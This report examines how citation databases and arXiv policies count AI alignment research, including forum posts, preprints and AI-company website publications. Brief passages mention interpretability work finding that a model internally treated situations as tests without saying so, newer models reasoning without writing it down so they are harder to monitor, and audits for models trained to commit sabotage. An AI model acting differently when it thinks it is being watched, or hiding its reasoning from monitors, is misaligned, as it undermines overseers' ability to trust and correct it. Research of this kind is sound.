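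OpenAlex had not fixed every problem with arXiv by spring 2026. Its *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026) included arXiv bugs in the quarter's plans, such as missing PDFs and errors in the records of where copies are held. The 24% figure is a good reason to check whether a particular alignment paper has a record, but it is not a reliable estimate of how many are missing now.

### Missing reference lists and the Walden rebuild

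Preprints also lose citations when the papers that cite them have no reference list in OpenAlex. In 2024, *An analysis of the suitability of OpenAlex for bibliometric analyses* recommended extracting references from full texts instead of relying on the lists that publishers make openly available.

Zhou, Liang and Acuna (2026), in *Widespread reference missingness disparities in open scholarly metadata*, found that reference lists were more often missing for articles from less prestigious institutions, lower-impact journals and authors in poorer countries. Among articles from the Global South that were below the median for both institutional prestige and journal impact, 57% had no references in the metadata.

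*Coverage and metadata completeness and accuracy of African research publications in OpenAlex* (2024) reports that, in a sample of African publications, 39% of the missing references pointed to works that OpenAlex had already indexed, so these references should have been easy to count.

OpenAlex replaced its entire software system in early November 2025. In *Data Version 2 ("Walden") is now default for OpenAlex*, Priem (2025) announced better extraction of references and 190 million additional works from repositories and DataCite, an agency that registers DOIs mainly for datasets and repository items. Priem (2026) explains in *Data update (repository source attribution fix)* that the new system also creates records directly from repository data. Previously, that data mostly supplemented records from publishers. This should help papers that exist only in a repository.

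Haupka (2026), in *Walden*, compared copies of the database from before and after the change, for works published between 2018 and 2024. References in journal articles from Elsevier rose by 8%, or about 16.5 million. In journal articles from the engineering publisher IEEE, they rose by 15%, even though the number of articles fell slightly.

The results for conferences are less reassuring. The number of records with a conference as their main source fell by 42%, from 1.33 million to 0.77 million. Some of these papers may have moved to another category, since the number of records with no source type rose by 4.7 million. Haupka's analysis of references covers only journal articles, so it doesn't show whether the rebuild improved the reference lists of conference papers and preprints, which matter more for alignment.

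Counts also changed after the rebuild. In *Questions on snapshot variance and ID drops*, Han (2026) compared OpenAlex data from November 2025 and May 2026 on the University of Arizona's 2024 publications. The number of works rose by 19% and their citations by 24%. About 87,400 citation links were new, while 15,400 earlier ones had disappeared. Six months of new research must account for some of the increase, but it can't explain the missing links. Two studies of the same alignment researchers could therefore get different results just because they used OpenAlex in different months.

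### Google Scholar's wider reach

Google Scholar avoids many of these problems by searching the web for copies of a paper and pooling their citations. When the forum users looked up *Attention Is All You Need*, Google Scholar had grouped about 70 versions of it.

The standard evidence for Google Scholar's wider reach is older than OpenAlex. In *Google Scholar, Microsoft Academic, Scopus, Dimensions, Web of Science, and OpenCitations' COCI* (2021), Martín-Martín, Thelwall and colleagues collected about 3.07 million citations to 2,515 highly cited documents published in English in 2006. Google Scholar had 88% of the citations, Scopus 57% and Web of Science 52%. Google Scholar also had about nine in ten of the citations found by each of the other databases.

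In an earlier comparison, published in 2018, the same group found that 48% to 65% of the citations found only by Google Scholar, depending on the field, came from sources other than journals, such as theses, books, conference papers and unpublished documents. These citing works tended to have fewer citations themselves. Google Scholar's broad coverage is mostly an advantage for alignment research, because so many of the papers that cite a preprint are also preprints. But these comparisons covered famous documents from 2006, so we can't use them to estimate a coverage rate for alignment papers today.

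The disadvantage of Google Scholar is poorer data. *Google Scholar's citation errors skew h-index leaderboards* (Grove) describes profiles that credit researchers with papers they did not write. One such mistake can add thousands of citations to the wrong person's total, which distorts a ranking of individuals far more than it distorts a single paper's citation count. Someone using Google Scholar to compare alignment researchers should check the list of papers on each profile before using its total.

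### Which errors matter most for alignment papers

A paper that remains a preprint has a total of zero in the main citation counts of Web of Science and Scopus, however many journal articles cite it, because it has no published version. This is true of the two Anthropic papers that *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* used as starting points.

In OpenAlex, the greatest risk is a missing or badly merged record, especially for a conference paper without a DOI. The errors vary too much from paper to paper for a standard correction to fix them. Adding 5% to everyone's total would roughly make up for the average loss that Donner found in Web of Science, but it would barely correct the count for a paper that had lost most of its citations.

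Missing reference lists affect far more papers, but they distort comparisons between researchers less. Suppose OpenAlex lacks the lists of one in five papers that cite alignment research. If those papers cite the same mix of work as the others, every researcher loses about 20% of their citations, and each one's share of the total hardly changes. Failed matches between references and existing records also mostly leave these shares unchanged. The shares do change if the papers with missing lists cite different people. Given what Zhou and colleagues found, researchers whose readers are mainly at less prestigious institutions probably lose more than average.

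*IdeaTaste* (2026), a study of how language models judge research ideas, found that every citation index it tested lagged on recent preprints. This delay cancels out only when comparing the citation counts of papers of similar age. An index should miss about the same share of citations to two alignment papers posted in the same month, but it will miss a larger share for a researcher who posted a first paper this year than for one whose papers are mostly five years old.

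## What happens to citations of a forum or blog post?

In 2020 a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist published *interpreting GPT* on LessWrong. The post describes a simple way to look inside GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. GPT-2 passes text through a stack of layers, then converts the last layer's output into a probability for every word that could come next. Nostalgebraist applied this conversion to the earlier layers' outputs too. The resulting guesses made intuitive sense, so a reader could follow how the prediction changed from layer to layer. Nostalgebraist called the method the "logit lens" and had not seen anyone else describe it.

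Other researchers adopted the post's method, the logit lens. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) builds on the post, reports that the original method fails to give plausible predictions for some other models, such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and offers a replacement with a trained adjustment for each layer. A later forum post, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, used the logit lens as the baseline for a newer method from Anthropic. Software for inspecting language models includes a logit lens display, and teaching material on interpretability presents the post as the first attempt to read the internals of a GPT-like model.

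The tuned lens paper cites the post as "nostalgebraist, 2020". The table shows what each database's rules imply for such a reference, assuming the database covers the citing paper.

| Database | What happens to the reference | Does the post have a record? |
|---|---|---|
| Web of Science and Scopus | Stays as a secondary entry | No |
| OpenAlex | Disappears | Only if a repository that OpenAlex harvests has a copy |
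| Google Scholar | Can count towards the post | Possibly, from the web page or from references alone |

The tuned lens paper came out as an arXiv preprint, so the main counts in Web of Science and Scopus exclude its references. When a journal article cites the post, a cited-reference search in either database can find the entry.

Anyone using that search has to guess how authors wrote the reference. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* cites a post by Richard Ngo about different kinds of misalignment, but lists the author as "Alignment Forum". A search for Ngo's name would miss this citation, and a ranking of authors based on these entries would credit the website.

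OpenAlex doesn't list references to documents it has no records for, so nobody can search for them there. If a paper cites 30 other papers and 10 forum posts without records, OpenAlex shows at most 30 references and no sign of the rest. It is therefore impossible to count the citations that forum posts have lost using OpenAlex alone. References to other informal documents also go missing. In the article that Borrego and Urbano checked by hand, three of the four missing references were to US Department of Education documents.

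Credit can also move to another work. A researcher who learned about both lenses from the 2023 paper may cite only that paper. Someone tracing the idea back through OpenAlex's citation links would then reach the tuned lens paper but not the post, because OpenAlex has no link from the paper to the post.

### When Google Scholar lists a post

Google Scholar has no rule against individual forum posts. According to its *Search Help*, it may or may not include shorter pieces such as announcements, and it usually leaves out documents without a title or an author. But a forum that mixes research with event notices and personal essays would have difficulty meeting the requirement that a site consist mainly of scholarly articles.

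The software also has to recognise the post as an article. It looks for meta tags, which are labels in a page's code that readers don't normally see. Google Scholar needs tags for the title, the full name of at least the first author and the year of publication. If one is missing, the software ignores the rest and guesses from the page's layout.

The software that reads references also handles forum posts poorly. It needs a reference list with a formal entry for each work, but forum authors usually just link to a source mid-sentence. Google Scholar could therefore index a post and count the citations to it, but miss most of the post's own citations to other people's work.

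Google Scholar does include some forum posts. In November 2022, Slattery (2022) reported in *Google Scholar is now listing (some) EA Forum posts* that posts from the Effective Altruism Forum had started to appear in search results, often under the wrong titles. A commenter who worked in search engine optimisation blamed missing meta tags, which fits Google's description of how the software works. Another reader said that Alignment Forum posts had been visible for some time.

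The same commenter found about 48 posts from the Effective Altruism Forum by restricting a search to its web address, but that number is unreliable. Google warns against measuring coverage this way, because the search covers only the main copy of each work and estimates the total from a small part of the index. It recommends searching for several dozen titles instead.

Google Scholar can also create an entry for a work it hasn't found, using references in other articles. It marks these entries "[citation]". In 2008, Google Scholar's *Help* explained that much scholarly literature was still offline. A forum post is online, but references to it could still produce one of these entries if the software doesn't recognise the page as an article.

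This method can produce a citation total for a post that has none in OpenAlex, but it can also produce one for a paper that does not exist. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) describes a Google Scholar record that names three authors for a 2024 paper nobody had written. At least one conference paper cited it. An entry in Google Scholar is therefore only weak evidence that a work exists, and someone compiling citations to forum posts should open each post and check some of the papers that supposedly cite it.

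Authors with their own websites can improve their chances of getting into Google Scholar, evidently even if they use a pseudonym. In the discussion under *Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern describes getting a personal site indexed there with about ten lines of tags. Gwern copied the idea from another site that was already indexed, and still has to merge duplicate entries by hand.

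Forum users can't change the code of the site they post on. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, pointed out in the same discussion that the forums could easily generate a ready-made reference for each post, but that this would be much less useful if Google Scholar didn't also crawl the posts. In 2022, a developer at the Effective Altruism Forum considered adding tags but worried that Google might see them as spam, because most of the forum's content isn't academic.

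### Turning a post into an arXiv paper

In 2022 several alignment researchers argued that many forum posts should also be on arXiv. More people outside the alignment community would find them there, and some might build on the work or send useful criticism. A paper with visible citations would also attract more readers, who might cite it in turn. The researchers would leave out most posts as too slight or of interest only to forum readers, but they thought a suitable one might take less than an hour to prepare.

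The best example of a post successfully turned into a paper is one on Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to stop working once people aim for it. Scott Garrabrant published the original post, and David Manheim pushed for the paper version. The arXiv version received 7 citations in its first year and about 50 more by 2022. Manheim also mentioned two newer conversions, posted on arXiv the year before, that had no citations in Google Scholar yet.

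These figures don't show how much influence the conversion added. Some people who cited the Goodhart paper might have cited the post if the paper had not existed, and most databases would have missed those citations. So at least part of the increase could come from a change in what databases can count.

The work also took much longer than an hour. Issa Rice logged 89 hours turning a post about one area of alignment theory into a paper, after spending perhaps 20 hours or less writing the post, not counting most of the reading and thinking. Manheim, the co-author, spent another 20 to 60 hours on the conversion, for a total of roughly 110 to 150. At the upper end, a researcher who converted ten posts a year would spend 1,500 hours doing so, most of a working year.

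Much of the work done in that time improved the paper. Manheim found the extra writing, figures and citations worthwhile, but saw little value in adopting a more scholarly style or struggling with margins and diagram software. Language models can now do most of the formatting, so a conversion in 2026 should take less time than these numbers suggest. Someone still has to check the claims and find the relevant literature, although the models can help with both.

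A forum post that has been converted into a paper may still not get onto arXiv. In 2022 Nanda worked out how a small neural network "groks", meaning it suddenly switches from memorising its training examples to solving the problem in general. Nanda printed the forum post to a PDF and submitted it, but arXiv's moderators refused it, giving "Blog post" as the type of content. One moderator apparently liked the research, so other forum users assumed the layout was the problem. Nanda then submitted a properly typeset version, and the moderators refused that too.

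Moderation kept the research off arXiv for some months, but it appeared there in January 2023 as *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, with four co-authors. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, published it that year. The post had a quite different title, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, so software that merges versions by comparing titles probably wouldn't connect the two. Early citations of the post would then not count towards the paper.

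Steven Byrnes had a similar experience with a series of posts on the safety of brain-like AI. Byrnes hired someone to convert the series into a PDF, but arXiv rejected it without saying why. The document had a single column, a casual tone, some funny pictures and an unusual mix of subjects, and Byrnes could only guess which of these mattered. The PDF ended up on OSF, another repository.

Some researchers thought arXiv was right to be strict. One suggested that posts that took less than 300 hours of work should generally stay off the server, and warned that arXiv's moderators reject papers at the level of a Stanford undergraduate project. The Goodhart paper might not have met the 300-hour threshold. Manheim estimated that the original discussion took about 50 hours and the extension another 100, in addition to a post that took well under 300 hours to write.

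Authors may also have little reason to turn a post into a paper. In a separate debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, one user argued that a careful forum post reaches about ten times as many readers as an academic paper that took the same effort, and that posts which only link to a long PDF lose around 80% of their readers. Others replied that an author can publish in both places. One commenter, who had spent years reviewing evidence for governments and industry, couldn't recall a report that included a forum post. None of them produced data, but all of them could be right because they were talking about different readers. A researcher whose intended readers are already on the Alignment Forum gains little from converting a post except citations that databases can count.

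### arXiv's rules since 2025

arXiv has since made some conversions harder. *Attention Authors* (2025) announced that the computer science section would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer reviewed and accepted them. A position paper argues for a view instead of reporting new results. The rule doesn't affect a post like Nanda's, which contains experiments. It does affect conceptual work, which Kirchner and colleagues found mostly on the forum. Rice and Manheim's paper sets out the arguments for a research agenda, so moderators today might well ask for peer review first.

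The second change concerns who can submit. Newcomers to a section of arXiv used to need either an email address from a recognised institution or an endorsement from an established author. According to its *latest news* page, arXiv stopped accepting institutional addresses in place of endorsements on 21 January 2026. Most newcomers now need a personal endorsement from someone with enough recent papers in the field. People who have already posted in the same section are exempt.

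Mathematics has a partial exception. *Math Endorsement* explains that an author can still qualify automatically if they have an institutional address and have claimed an earlier paper that a co-author submitted. An independent researcher without such an address can't use this route.

The January rule makes newcomers at universities worse off but doesn't change the formal position of independents, who never had the institutional shortcut. A doctoral student can ask a supervisor for an endorsement, and an engineer at an AI company can ask a colleague, but an independent researcher may have to write to strangers. *Open Letter* (2026) describes how one independent researcher disclosed a disability and asked arXiv for another way in as an accommodation. arXiv replied that it could not make exceptions. This is one person's account of a single case, so it is weak evidence of how often independents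 fail to find an endorser. Those in alignment may do better than most, because programmes such as MATS introduce them to people who publish on arXiv.

An endorsement doesn't guarantee acceptance either. It only allows someone to submit, and the moderators can still refuse the paper, as they refused Nanda's.

arXiv has good reasons for being stricter. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* reports that submissions passed 30,000 for the first time in March 2026. It also describes a new penalty for authors who leave obvious traces of unchecked AI output in a paper, such as a chatbot's offer to make further changes. They receive a one-year ban, after which a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before arXiv will. Someone who gets a language model to turn a post into a paper should read the result very carefully.

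Authors can instead use a repository that is less selective than arXiv. *Open Letter*, a complaint about being unable to post on arXiv, is on Zenodo. OpenAlex harvests Zenodo, so *Open Letter* can get an OpenAlex record more easily than the logit lens post can.

### Does leaving posts out keep bad research out?

Anyone can publish a forum post without approval from an editor or referee, so a database that leaves posts out might give a smaller but more trustworthy picture of the field. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) focused on peer-reviewed research because it ensured "a standard of quality and rigor", and they searched Web of Science and Scopus because both databases cover many disciplines.

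Their search, completed in November 2023, combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". It returned 2,666 papers. They added 117 more by following citations from 11 influential papers, to catch important work that had not been peer reviewed. After reading titles, abstracts and then full texts, they kept 383 of the 2,783.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledged that their focus excluded a significant part of AI safety research, that results often appear first on arXiv, and that the extra 117 papers didn't make up for this. They also left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which they described as central platforms for certain communities, and said a truly comprehensive study would analyse those forums too.

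Leaving out forum posts doesn't undermine their conclusion that researchers do a great deal of concrete work on the safety of current AI systems, because 383 papers are enough to support it. But it could have changed their ranking of eight types of risk by number of papers, which put "noise and outliers" first and "undesirable behavior" last. One of their examples of undesirable behavior is a paper on corrigibility, the problem of building an AI system that lets people correct it, which is a standard subject on the Alignment Forum. The ranking also reflects the search term "robust", which must have brought in many papers about noisy data.

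The difference between citations to posts and citations from posts matters for citation counts. When a peer-reviewed paper cites the logit lens post, the paper's authors have judged the post relevant, and referees have had a chance to object. Dropping that citation discards their judgment without keeping citations from unreviewed work out of the count, because the citing paper is reviewed.

Quality control can't justify OpenAlex's omissions. Borrego and Urbano found that OpenAlex had records for more than 1.7 million library guides, which are web pages where librarians list useful resources. It would also be more likely to include a bad post with a DOI than a good post without one.

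Peer review also lets through errors that a simple check would catch. *HalluCitation Matters* found invented references in about 300 of the many thousands of papers at the ACL conferences, the main venues for research on language processing. The references could have come from AI tools or faulty database entries, but either way the authors had not looked up the works they cited, and the referees had not noticed.

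There is little evidence on alignment papers in particular. Navaie (2026) checked ten of them for five signs of careful practice in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. Nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks in substance, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and only one met the standard for transparency. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim.

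Ten papers can't settle much. When none of n papers has a feature, the upper end of the 95% interval that Navaie used is

z² / (n + z²) = 3.84 / (10 + 3.84) = 27.8%

where z is 1.96. Even if the ten were a random sample, the true share could therefore be more than a quarter. Navaie was the only person to code the papers, and was also proposing a code of conduct that would require independent verification. A larger study, with at least 30 papers and a second coder, is under way.

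The replication result also has a simpler explanation. A paper announcing a new finding can cite a replication only if the researchers arranged an outside check before publishing. The pilot suggests that few alignment researchers do this, but it doesn't measure how often others test a result afterwards. It also left out forum posts, so it doesn't show whether forum posts do any better.

Some later testing is published on forums. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* tested Anthropic's claim that its method corrects a weakness of the logit lens in a model's early layers. On the small version of GPT-2, the newer method did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers. On the medium version, it did better at one layer of 23, by the narrowest possible margin. Using more data and making several other changes didn't alter the result. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so the method may still work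 on the models it was meant for, and the testers could have made a mistake that a referee would have caught. But a database that excludes forum posts has no record of the test, though it can still count new citations of the paper that the test challenges.

The tuned lens paper showed in 2023 that the logit lens failed on certain models. Nostalgebraist had already noticed something similar, and in May 2021 updated the logit lens post with links to tests on other models, including GPT-Neo, and to a variant that worked much better on some of them. Forum authors can correct their work quickly, but a reader who follows a 2020 citation can't be sure which version the citing author saw.

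The case for a filter is much stronger when the citations come from posts. Writing up a result for publication often improves it, as Rice and Manheim found, and a referee can ask an author to remove irrelevant references, but nobody does that for a forum post. If databases counted citations from posts, a researcher could inflate a friend's citation count by using a language model to produce a hundred posts in an afternoon. A database can guard against this by ignoring citations from posts while still counting the journal articles and conference papers that cite the logit lens post.

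## How is research counted when AI companies publish it on their own websites?

Anthropic publishes much of its research on its own website. At the start of December 2026, its *Research* page listed 50 posts from the alignment team, 35 from the interpretability team and 39 from the Frontier Red Team, which tests what the company's models are capable of. Some of these 124 posts only announce papers that are also on arXiv, so databases may include that work.

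Anthropic's interpretability team publishes full-length papers and short notes on a separate site, Transformer Circuits. One of the papers, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), has 20 authors and presents a way to translate a model's internal activity into readable text. One language model describes the activity in words, another tries to reconstruct the activity from the description, and training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions. Anthropic used the method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model's internal activity indicated that it was treating a situation as a test, although its output didn't mention this.

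The notes are much less formal. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improvement to the J-lens, the Anthropic method that other researchers had failed to replicate on GPT-2. The original J-lens averages measurements from many positions in a text, including some very noisy ones. The new version, the J++ lens, sorts the positions into clusters and mostly discards the clusters that give poor results. It also uses an idea from a LessWrong post. According to the introduction, readers should treat the updates like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting, and some will probably never become papers.

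Anyone who wants to cite the J++ lens has five pages to choose from. The note is on Transformer Circuits, the full write-up is on LessWrong, the code is on GitHub, the fitted lenses are on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and a demonstration is on a fifth site. Even a database with records for all five would need to merge them to count the citations correctly.

### From a strategy post to a system card

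In a more recent post, *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that Anthropic's interpretability researchers were moving away from trying to explain neural networks completely. They now give more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. As with a forum post, most databases won't count citations to the post.

One of Lindsey's reasons for the change is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. The evidence includes a result from section 6.6.4.10 of the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. A system card is a document that a company releases with a model to describe its abilities and safety tests. System cards can contain original experiments, but companies usually publish them on their own websites. One exception is the card for OpenAI's o1 model, which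 is on arXiv and can therefore get a record in OpenAlex.

Anthropic's alignment team also has its own outlet, the *Alignment Science Blog*. Recent entries include a test of whether the company's audits can catch models trained to commit overt sabotage, and two tools for testing model behaviour automatically. OpenAI has started a similar blog for its alignment research.

Google DeepMind's safety researchers mostly post their informal work directly on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and use their blog mainly to share papers. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues explained in a forum post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, why their team had given up its goal of fully reverse-engineering models. The post's LessWrong page includes the author and title tags that Google Scholar looks for, but apparently not the year tag that it also needs.

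### Five companies and six universities

Strauss and colleagues' comparison of companies and universities shows how much publishing habits can affect a ranking. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, of which 1,178 were about safety and reliability. For Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the universities, they searched OpenAlex for papers with terms such as "language model" or "transformer" in the title or abstract. For Anthropic and OpenAI, they added work from the companies' websites.

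The table gives their results for all generative AI research, using fractional counting.

| Organisation | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Meta | 64 | 12,584 | 196 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 11,973 | 32 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |
| **Five companies** | **1,527** | **119,845** | **78** |
| Stanford | 828 | 19,701 | 24 |
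| Carnegie Mellon | 878 | 17,030 | 19 |
| University of Washington | 433 | 13,010 | 30 |
| MIT | 607 | 12,276 | 20 |
| UC Berkeley | 421 | 9,705 | 23 |
| New York University | 411 | 7,136 | 17 |
| **Six universities** | **3,578** | **78,858** | **22** |

The companies wrote 30% of the papers and received 60% of the citations. Google's row, which covers the whole company and not only the DeepMind laboratory, contains 58% of the companies' citations. The other four companies have 50,392 citations, which is 39% of the total when Google's are excluded.

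These figures cover generative AI in general, and only about 14% of the papers concern safety and reliability. Universities produced 795 of the safety papers and companies 383, or 438 and 255 after dividing the credit. By the divided counts, companies' share of the safety papers is 37%, somewhat higher than their share of all the papers.

Strauss and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, in that order, each had far more citations for safety papers than any of the six universities, though the study doesn't give a combined total for each group. The companies' lead came mainly from papers on alignment and on testing models. Universities had much more influence in research on ethics and bias. The study's "safety and reliability" category includes that research, along with privacy and policy, so it is considerably broader than alignment.

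Topic alone doesn't explain the companies' advantage. After allowing for it, the researchers estimated that a company paper had about a 9% chance of being in the most cited 1%, compared with at most 1% or 2% for a university paper.

However, the two groups faced different entry rules. Strauss and colleagues counted everything Anthropic and OpenAI published, including research blog posts, as research on generative AI, except for system cards, product promotions and posts that repeated a paper. A university paper had to contain one of the search terms. A post on Anthropic's site could be included, but a similar post by a Berkeley researcher on the Alignment Forum could not.

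This difference probably affects the number of papers more than the number of citations, because few blog posts attract many citations that a database can count. Extra posts with no citations would lower a company's average citations per paper without changing its total citations. Some company work is also missing, since the researchers did not collect papers from Meta's website and took Google DeepMind's only from OpenAlex.

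### Filling in the missing papers

To add the Anthropic and OpenAI papers, Strauss and colleagues used software to collect the companies' web pages, combined them with an existing list of safety papers, and removed entries with duplicate titles. For citation counts, they used a commercial service that searches Google Scholar, trying a plain title search first and then exact and approximate title matches. This left 43 entries without a citation count.

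It isn't clear whether Google Scholar supplied every citation count or only those missing from OpenAlex. If it supplied only the missing ones, the website papers had an advantage, because Google Scholar usually finds more citations. But even if it gave everything from Anthropic and OpenAI 50% more citations than OpenAlex would have, correcting for this would only lower the companies' share from 60.3% to 58.5%.

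A bigger problem is that the dataset seems to be missing one of the most influential papers in alignment. In that 2022 paper, OpenAI researchers described InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that they had trained with human feedback to follow instructions. Strauss and colleagues put the paper's citations at about 13,000, but they noticed that their data instead contained an earlier version of the paper without a citation count.

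The titles may explain part of this. The paper is called *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, while the earlier version is called *Aligning language models to follow instructions*. Software that matches titles could easily fail to connect the two, which would leave the earlier version without the paper's citations. This doesn't explain why the paper had no entry of its own.

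The next table shows how much these gaps affect the companies' share. The universities have 78,858 citations in every row.

| Version of the data | Company citations | Company share |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 119,845 | 60.3% |
| Without Anthropic | 111,718 | 58.6% |
| Without Anthropic and OpenAI | 94,009 | 54.4% |
| As reported, plus InstructGPT | 132,845 | 62.8% |

The second row shows what happens if nobody adds Anthropic's papers by hand. The third row is an extreme case, because OpenAlex did have some of OpenAI's work. The InstructGPT figure is approximate, and Strauss and colleagues don't say where it came from. If it came from a different source or a later date than the other counts, adding it to the total slightly exaggerates the change. If InstructGPT had half as many citations, adding it would bring the companies' share to 61.6%.

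The companies have more than half of the citations in every version. Leaving out a smaller company changes their combined share by only a few percentage points, because Google has so many citations and OpenAlex records enough of its papers. Individual companies' totals change much more: Anthropic's would fall from 8,127 to zero without the website papers, and adding one missing paper would raise OpenAI's by 73%.

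InstructGPT also matters much more to the safety results than to the overall ones. Including it would raise the field's measured safety citations by 35% to 44%. This is a range because the study's chart gives numbers only for categories in which an organisation has at least 150 safety citations. Those numbers add up to about 29,500 across all eleven organisations, and the unlabelled categories could add at most 8,100.

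Counting InstructGPT would also change the order of the top companies. Anthropic ranks first for safety citations in the study, but all its research together has only 8,127 citations, so InstructGPT alone would put OpenAI ahead. This is a strong reason not to give the order much weight.

Strauss and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version in the journal *IEEE Access* in 2026. Its totals are still 9,439 papers, 1,178 of them on safety, which suggests that the dataset changed little, if at all. The AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers* (2025) links to the study's code on GitHub, so someone could repeat the analysis with InstructGPT included.

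### Did OpenAlex really have no Anthropic papers?

Strauss and colleagues state in a footnote that OpenAlex contained no papers from Anthropic. OpenAlex probably had records of such papers but had not linked them to the company. The researchers searched by organisation, and they note that OpenAlex includes most arXiv papers. Anthropic has posted well-known papers on arXiv, including *Constitutional AI*, which describes how to train a model using a written list of principles.

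According to OpenAlex's *Institutions*, the database links each work to the institutions its authors named, and each institution corresponds to an entry in the Research Organization Registry (ROR), a public list of organisations with permanent identifiers. The link can fail if the data OpenAlex receives about a preprint omits the authors' affiliations. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) cites an OECD estimate that only about 51% of AI publications in OpenAlex have affiliation data.

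If a database records a paper without an affiliation, the paper and its authors keep their citations, but their employer gets none. A ranking of alignment researchers could therefore be fairly accurate while a ranking of organisations from the same data left Anthropic out. The problem is worse for work that appears only on a company website, because it usually has no record to which anyone could add an affiliation.

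Other databases have undercounted Anthropic too. *Anthropic*, a page in the company tracker from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, lists nine AI articles from the company between 2014 and 2024, four of them on AI safety. That puts Anthropic 262nd among the companies in the tracker. The nine articles average about 61 citations each, or roughly 550 in total, which is around a fifteenth of the number that Strauss and colleagues found. The periods and counting rules differ, but surely not by enough to explain the gap. The same page estimates that Anthropic employs about 11 AI workers, fewer than the number of authors on the Transformer Circuits paper from May 2026.

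The tracker, which draws on Web of Science and other sources, won't improve because ETO archived the underlying dataset in May 2026. ETO's *Documentation* gives October 2025 as the dataset's last update.

OpenAlex may have linked some of Anthropic's papers to the company since the study, but there is no clear evidence either way. Affiliation data got worse for a while after the database was rebuilt in November 2025, especially for Elsevier articles, as SUB Göttingen's *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex* describes. In spring 2026, OpenAlex restored institution links for about 20 million works. These could include Anthropic papers, but OpenAlex's announcement doesn't mention the company.

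Another possible fix is COMET (2026), a dataset whose contributors include people at Stanford and the California Digital Library. The contributors extracted author affiliations from the text of arXiv papers posted up to December 2025 and matched them to ROR entries. This helps with the missing data because a paper's first page usually lists the authors' employers even when its arXiv record doesn't.

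Anyone who wants to know how a database currently counts Anthropic's papers should look up a few dozen by title and check the affiliations on each record. A search for the company's name would miss both papers that have no record and papers whose records list no affiliation.

### What a different inclusion rule leaves out

The existing list that Strauss and colleagues used came from *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024). Delaney and colleagues wanted to know which safety problems Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were working on, so they counted papers and ignored citations. They reviewed the companies' websites by hand and searched arXiv for papers with safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies.

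They found 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024. Of these, 31 were about improving how models learn from human feedback and 19 were about interpretability. There were none on safety problems that arise when several AI systems interact, and none on controlling AI systems that might be working against their developers. (A fault in the code had wrongly excluded some arXiv papers from the first version of the study, which shows how fragile such small numbers can be.)

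Delaney and colleagues left out research that companies had shared publicly in a form other than a paper or kept private. They acknowledged that this could be a significant limitation, since researchers may not want to go to the trouble of writing a paper. A LessWrong post about the study, also called *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, describes counting papers as crude because it ignores their quality and can miss valuable work in other formats. A zero in one of the categories therefore doesn't prove that the companies had done no research in it.

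The two studies also credit joint work differently. Suppose a paper has one author from OpenAI and nine from universities that Strauss and colleagues did not study. Strauss and colleagues would credit OpenAI with a tenth of the paper, whatever the order of the authors. Delaney and colleagues could credit OpenAI with the whole paper if its researcher is listed first. If a university researcher is listed first, they would include the paper only if OpenAI had put it on its website.

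The two studies differ even more in how they treat Google. Delaney and colleagues excluded Google Brain, the company's other main AI group, until it merged with DeepMind in April 2023. Strauss and colleagues counted all of Google together from the start. Their "Google DeepMind" is therefore much larger, and some of its 69,453 citations are to work by people who were never at DeepMind.

A short research note on Anthropic's website can count as a publication under Strauss and colleagues' rules. Delaney and colleagues would leave it out unless they considered it a paper. A Google DeepMind post that appears only on the Alignment Forum would be missing from both studies.

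## How much research stays unpublished, and can its influence be estimated?

Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much alignment research the companies leave unpublished. They publish some studies late or with passages missing, share others with only a few chosen outsiders, and keep others entirely internal.

Delaney and colleagues give several reasons why companies keep safety work private, apart from the trouble of writing a paper. The same research can make a model both safer and more capable, so publishing it could help a competitor or a foreign government. Publishing the details of a defence can also help people get around it. The reasons vary by topic, since research explaining how a model works is fairly harmless to publish, while some research on resisting attacks is safer to keep private.

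Strauss and colleagues add that companies may also avoid publicising findings that could hurt sales or attract regulators. If they do, the missing results are not a random sample, and the published ones will tend to make the companies' products look better than they are.

### Papers that come out late

The *Financial Times*, which spoke to current and former Google DeepMind scientists, reported in April 2025 that the company had started holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. It also reported that researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, and that the company had blocked a paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks papers on security vulnerabilities.

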